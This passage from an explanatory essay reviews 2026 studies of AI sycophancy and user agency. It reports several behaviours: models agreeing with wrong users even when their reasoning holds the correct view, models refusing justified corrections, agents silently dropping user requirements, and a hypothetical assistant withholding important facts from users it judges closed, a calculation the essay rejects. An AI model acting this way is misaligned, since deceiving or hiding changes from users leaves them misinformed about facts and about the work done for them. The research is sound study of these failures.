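The share of conversations in which a model collapses inevitably rises somewhat with length, because a longer argument gives the model more chances to give way, so the risk at each stage is more informative. With false assumptions, GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed in 25% of conversations in the first five turns, 27% of the remaining ones in the next five, and 15% of those still remaining in the five after that. It was therefore less likely to collapse over the next five turns in a conversation that had lasted ten turns than in a new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's risk rose instead, from 51% in the first five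 turns to 86% of the remaining conversations in the next five.

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) analysed cases in which models with readable reasoning gave in to a user who was wrong. In 50–89% of these cases, the reasoning still contained the correct position. When a simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning identified agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply agreed without the correction. The paper reports that this is the most common failure in models that are strong at reasoning. It is worse for the user than an assistant that defers, because the reply omits a warning that the assistant's reasoning still supports.

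Few real people would argue for 25 turns without conceding anything, so these rates probably overstate how often assistants give in during ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the conversations, including its own, though a human annotator agreed with its verdict on 88% of a sample. Because the simulated user was always wrong, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring everything the user said.

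### Refusing a justified correction

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a test that exposes this stubbornness. They gave a model a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question and attributed it either to the user or to a reliable source, such as an expert or textbook. On half of the questions, the model's first answer had been wrong and the suggestion was correct.

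Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. On a test of sycophancy alone, Opus 5 would look far better. But it also adopted only 27% of suggestions from reliable sources, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Opus 5 rejected most suggestions from both groups, even when changing its answer would have been justified. Sonnet 5 adopted too many of the users' suggestions but distinguished more between users and reliable sources.

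Telling the models to resist users didn't solve this. Instructions that mentioned only the user made models less responsive to reliable sources as well as to users, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four newest models). In smaller open models, disabling a few of the internal connections that supported agreement with users also weakened responses to reliable corrections.

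Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy arises partly because models give the user's word too much weight as evidence. They found that models followed a user's wrong belief roughly as often when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would. The prospect of approval therefore seems to have had little effect while the models were answering, though earlier training on approval could still have produced the habit.

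A user can also make a claim more persuasive by attributing it to another source. Most models changed their answers nearly as often when the user reported a lookup tool's result as when the tool returned it directly. A user who says "the profiler shows that the database is the bottleneck" could therefore sway a coding assistant almost as much as the profiler's own output would, so the assistant should run the profiler itself if it can.

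Training has the same difficulty as instructions. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B then yielded 33 points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes 49–54 points less often when shown good evidence. Training on both skills together worked better, although every model still failed to improve at both on at least one of the four question sets. Sinha (2026) likewise found in *SycoBench-600*, which covered seven assistants, that being willing to update doesn't mean being able to tell good corrections from bad ones.

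### Leaving decisions to the user

These tests concern what the assistant says is true, while *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) examined how it treats a user's choices. The benchmark scored 25 models on six behaviours, using 500 test messages per behaviour. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, graded each reply by starting from ten points and deducting points for each fault.

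One behaviour is "Defer Important Decisions", where deferring means leaving a decision to the user rather than carrying out the user's plan. In each test, a user asks the assistant to make an important life decision for them, gives reasons such as stress, and says they will act on the answer. On average, Anthropic's models scored 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. A typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

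A low score doesn't necessarily mean an assistant took over the decision. People can ask for a recommendation and still make up their own minds, and a friend who refused to give one might be less helpful. Each test also consists of a single message, so the tests can't show whether the assistant would accept the user's answer.

Another behaviour comes closer to steering. A user who cares greatly about something odd, such as palindromes, must choose between that and an ordinary benefit such as money, and the assistant's score falls if it pushes the user towards the money. Anthropic's models scored lowest, at 25.1%, while Meta's scored 56.2% and xAI's 52.0%. Anthropic's models, which most often left big decisions to the user, therefore also most often steered users away from unusual values. Carla, who would pay extra to be rid of her old code, might find such an assistant respectful about whether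 to change jobs but tiresome about her program.

The newest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025, and developers have since replaced them. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage using the scores to rank models, because people disagree about what supports a user's agency. Human raters agreed with one another less than o3 agreed with their average rating.

More recent models still differ in whether they tell the user about a change of plan. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 86 everyday tasks, with another model playing the user. When a user's requirements couldn't all be met, most GPT and Claude models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, explained the conflict and offered an alternative. Qwen's and Google's models more often broke or altered a requirement without making this clear. A user who wants a rewrite by Friday could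 find out on Friday that the assistant had dropped half the features to meet the deadline.

### What agreement does to the user

An assistant's agreement can also make the user less open. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) first compared the advice of 11 models with human advice. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. When forum readers had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

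The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. After eight turns, people who talked with the sycophantic model felt about 25% more strongly that they were in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They were also more inclined to use their model again.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. The effects on their sense of being right were larger, at 62% and 43%. Making the reply sound warmer didn't significantly change the results, and neither did telling people whether a person or an AI had written it.

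These measures are ratings of what people intended to do, so they don't show how many actually failed to apologise. The design also compares two kinds of advice with each other, so it's unclear how much of the gap arose because agreement made people surer of their views and how much because disagreement made them less sure. *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (2026) found a similar pattern in a study of 31 people who discussed moral dilemmas. Sycophantic replies made them more confident but less open-minded, while neutral replies were uncomfortable at first but led to more flexible thinking.

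This means that giving in makes it harder for a steering assistant to change the user's course later. Suppose the assistant praises the rewrite on Monday to avoid an argument, and this lowers the user's openness from 0.5 to 0.3. On Tuesday it finds a good reason for a repair that would be worth 1. At a cost of 0.32, arguing is no longer worthwhile, but it would have been if the assistant had helped on Monday without praising the rewrite.

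### What developers ask for in writing

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. It was first published in 2024 and has been substantially revised since. In *Our Approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that people need to know how and why an AI treats them as it does before they can question it.

An expanded version of OpenAI's Model Spec from early 2025 addresses most of the choices in the program example. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists "Don't be sycophantic" and "Do not lie" among the rules that have the same rank as a user's instructions. "Highlight possible misalignments" and a rule about asking clarifying questions "when appropriate" rank lower, as guidelines. The Decoder quotes OpenAI's aim that a model should act as "a firm sounding board" for ideas and not hand out praise. According to OpenAI's overview, a separate part of the document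 balances the user's autonomy against the risk of helping someone do harm.

Under these rules, the assistant in the program case should point out that a rewrite may not serve the user's goal, avoid praising the plan insincerely, and then help with it. The insulin pump case falls under the part about harm. But words such as "possible" and "appropriate" leave a lot to the model's judgement, including how serious a concern must be before the assistant mentions it and whether to mention it again next week.

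A written rule does not guarantee the behaviour either. OpenAI had already published its rule against sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew for being sycophantic. Song and colleagues found that instructions easily changed some of their models' habits but hardly affected others.

### Would an estimate of openness help?

Developers could give an assistant an explicit estimate of how willing the user is to revise a plan. The main practical argument for this is that it would reduce repeated objections. An assistant that keeps no record of the user's refusals might object to a planned rewrite in each of 15 sessions, which would lose far more than a repair could gain. An assistant that had recorded the first refusal would object once and then help. The estimate could also help the assistant choose better moments to object.

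Another benefit is that the assistant could keep its estimate of the user separate from its estimate of the plan. If a user says only "no", the assistant should mostly lower its estimate of their openness, but if the user says that a library is losing support, it should revise its opinion of the repair. An assistant that confuses the two can capitulate to a bare refusal as if it were evidence about the code, or stubbornly dismiss real evidence as resistance. Findings by Shapira and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues suggest that current models have trouble making this distinction, though writing down two numbers wouldn't necessarily fix the problem. The closest test is PUMA, the counselling system that tracks a client's readiness to change, where the benefit came from a few simulated clients.

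The first objection to scoring how easily users change their minds is that it is a form of profiling. The score would be valuable to anyone who wanted to sell them something. It could also be used in unrelated decisions, although the table and hallway experiments suggest that behaviour in one task is a poor guide to behaviour in the next. For example, a user who refuses to abandon a rewrite may be willing to change databases.

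A more serious objection is that the assistant might withhold the truth from people it considers closed. Suppose a user has refused two arguments for a repair, so the assistant's mean estimate of their openness is 0.17. It then discovers that the new version can't produce one of the user's monthly reports, which makes a repair better by 1. On average, speaking up gains 0.17 and loses 0.32, so silence has the higher expected value. The user would find out about the missing report only at the end of the month, though the assistant would have told someone with a reputation for flexibility. The assistant would also never discover that it had misjudged the user, because it had stopped giving them anything to respond to.

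The calculation goes wrong because it treats information as useful only if the information changes the user's plan. Someone who is certain to continue with the rewrite can still use the warning, for example by producing the report another way. An assistant should therefore report important new facts regardless of how likely it thinks the user is to change course. It should use that estimate only to decide when to raise the facts and whether to repeat an argument the user has already heard.

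With that limit in place, a simple rule would serve much of the same purpose as estimating how open the user is to changing course: state a concern once, help if the user still wants the plan, and raise it again only when there is something new to say. This requires a record of the conversation but no score for the user. The assistant could keep a note such as "Suggested a repair on Monday; user prefers a rewrite; mention it again if the database is staying," and let the user read, correct or delete it. An estimate of openness would help most where the rule gives no answer, such as when a large loss might justify a second warning but the user has already said they understood the first.
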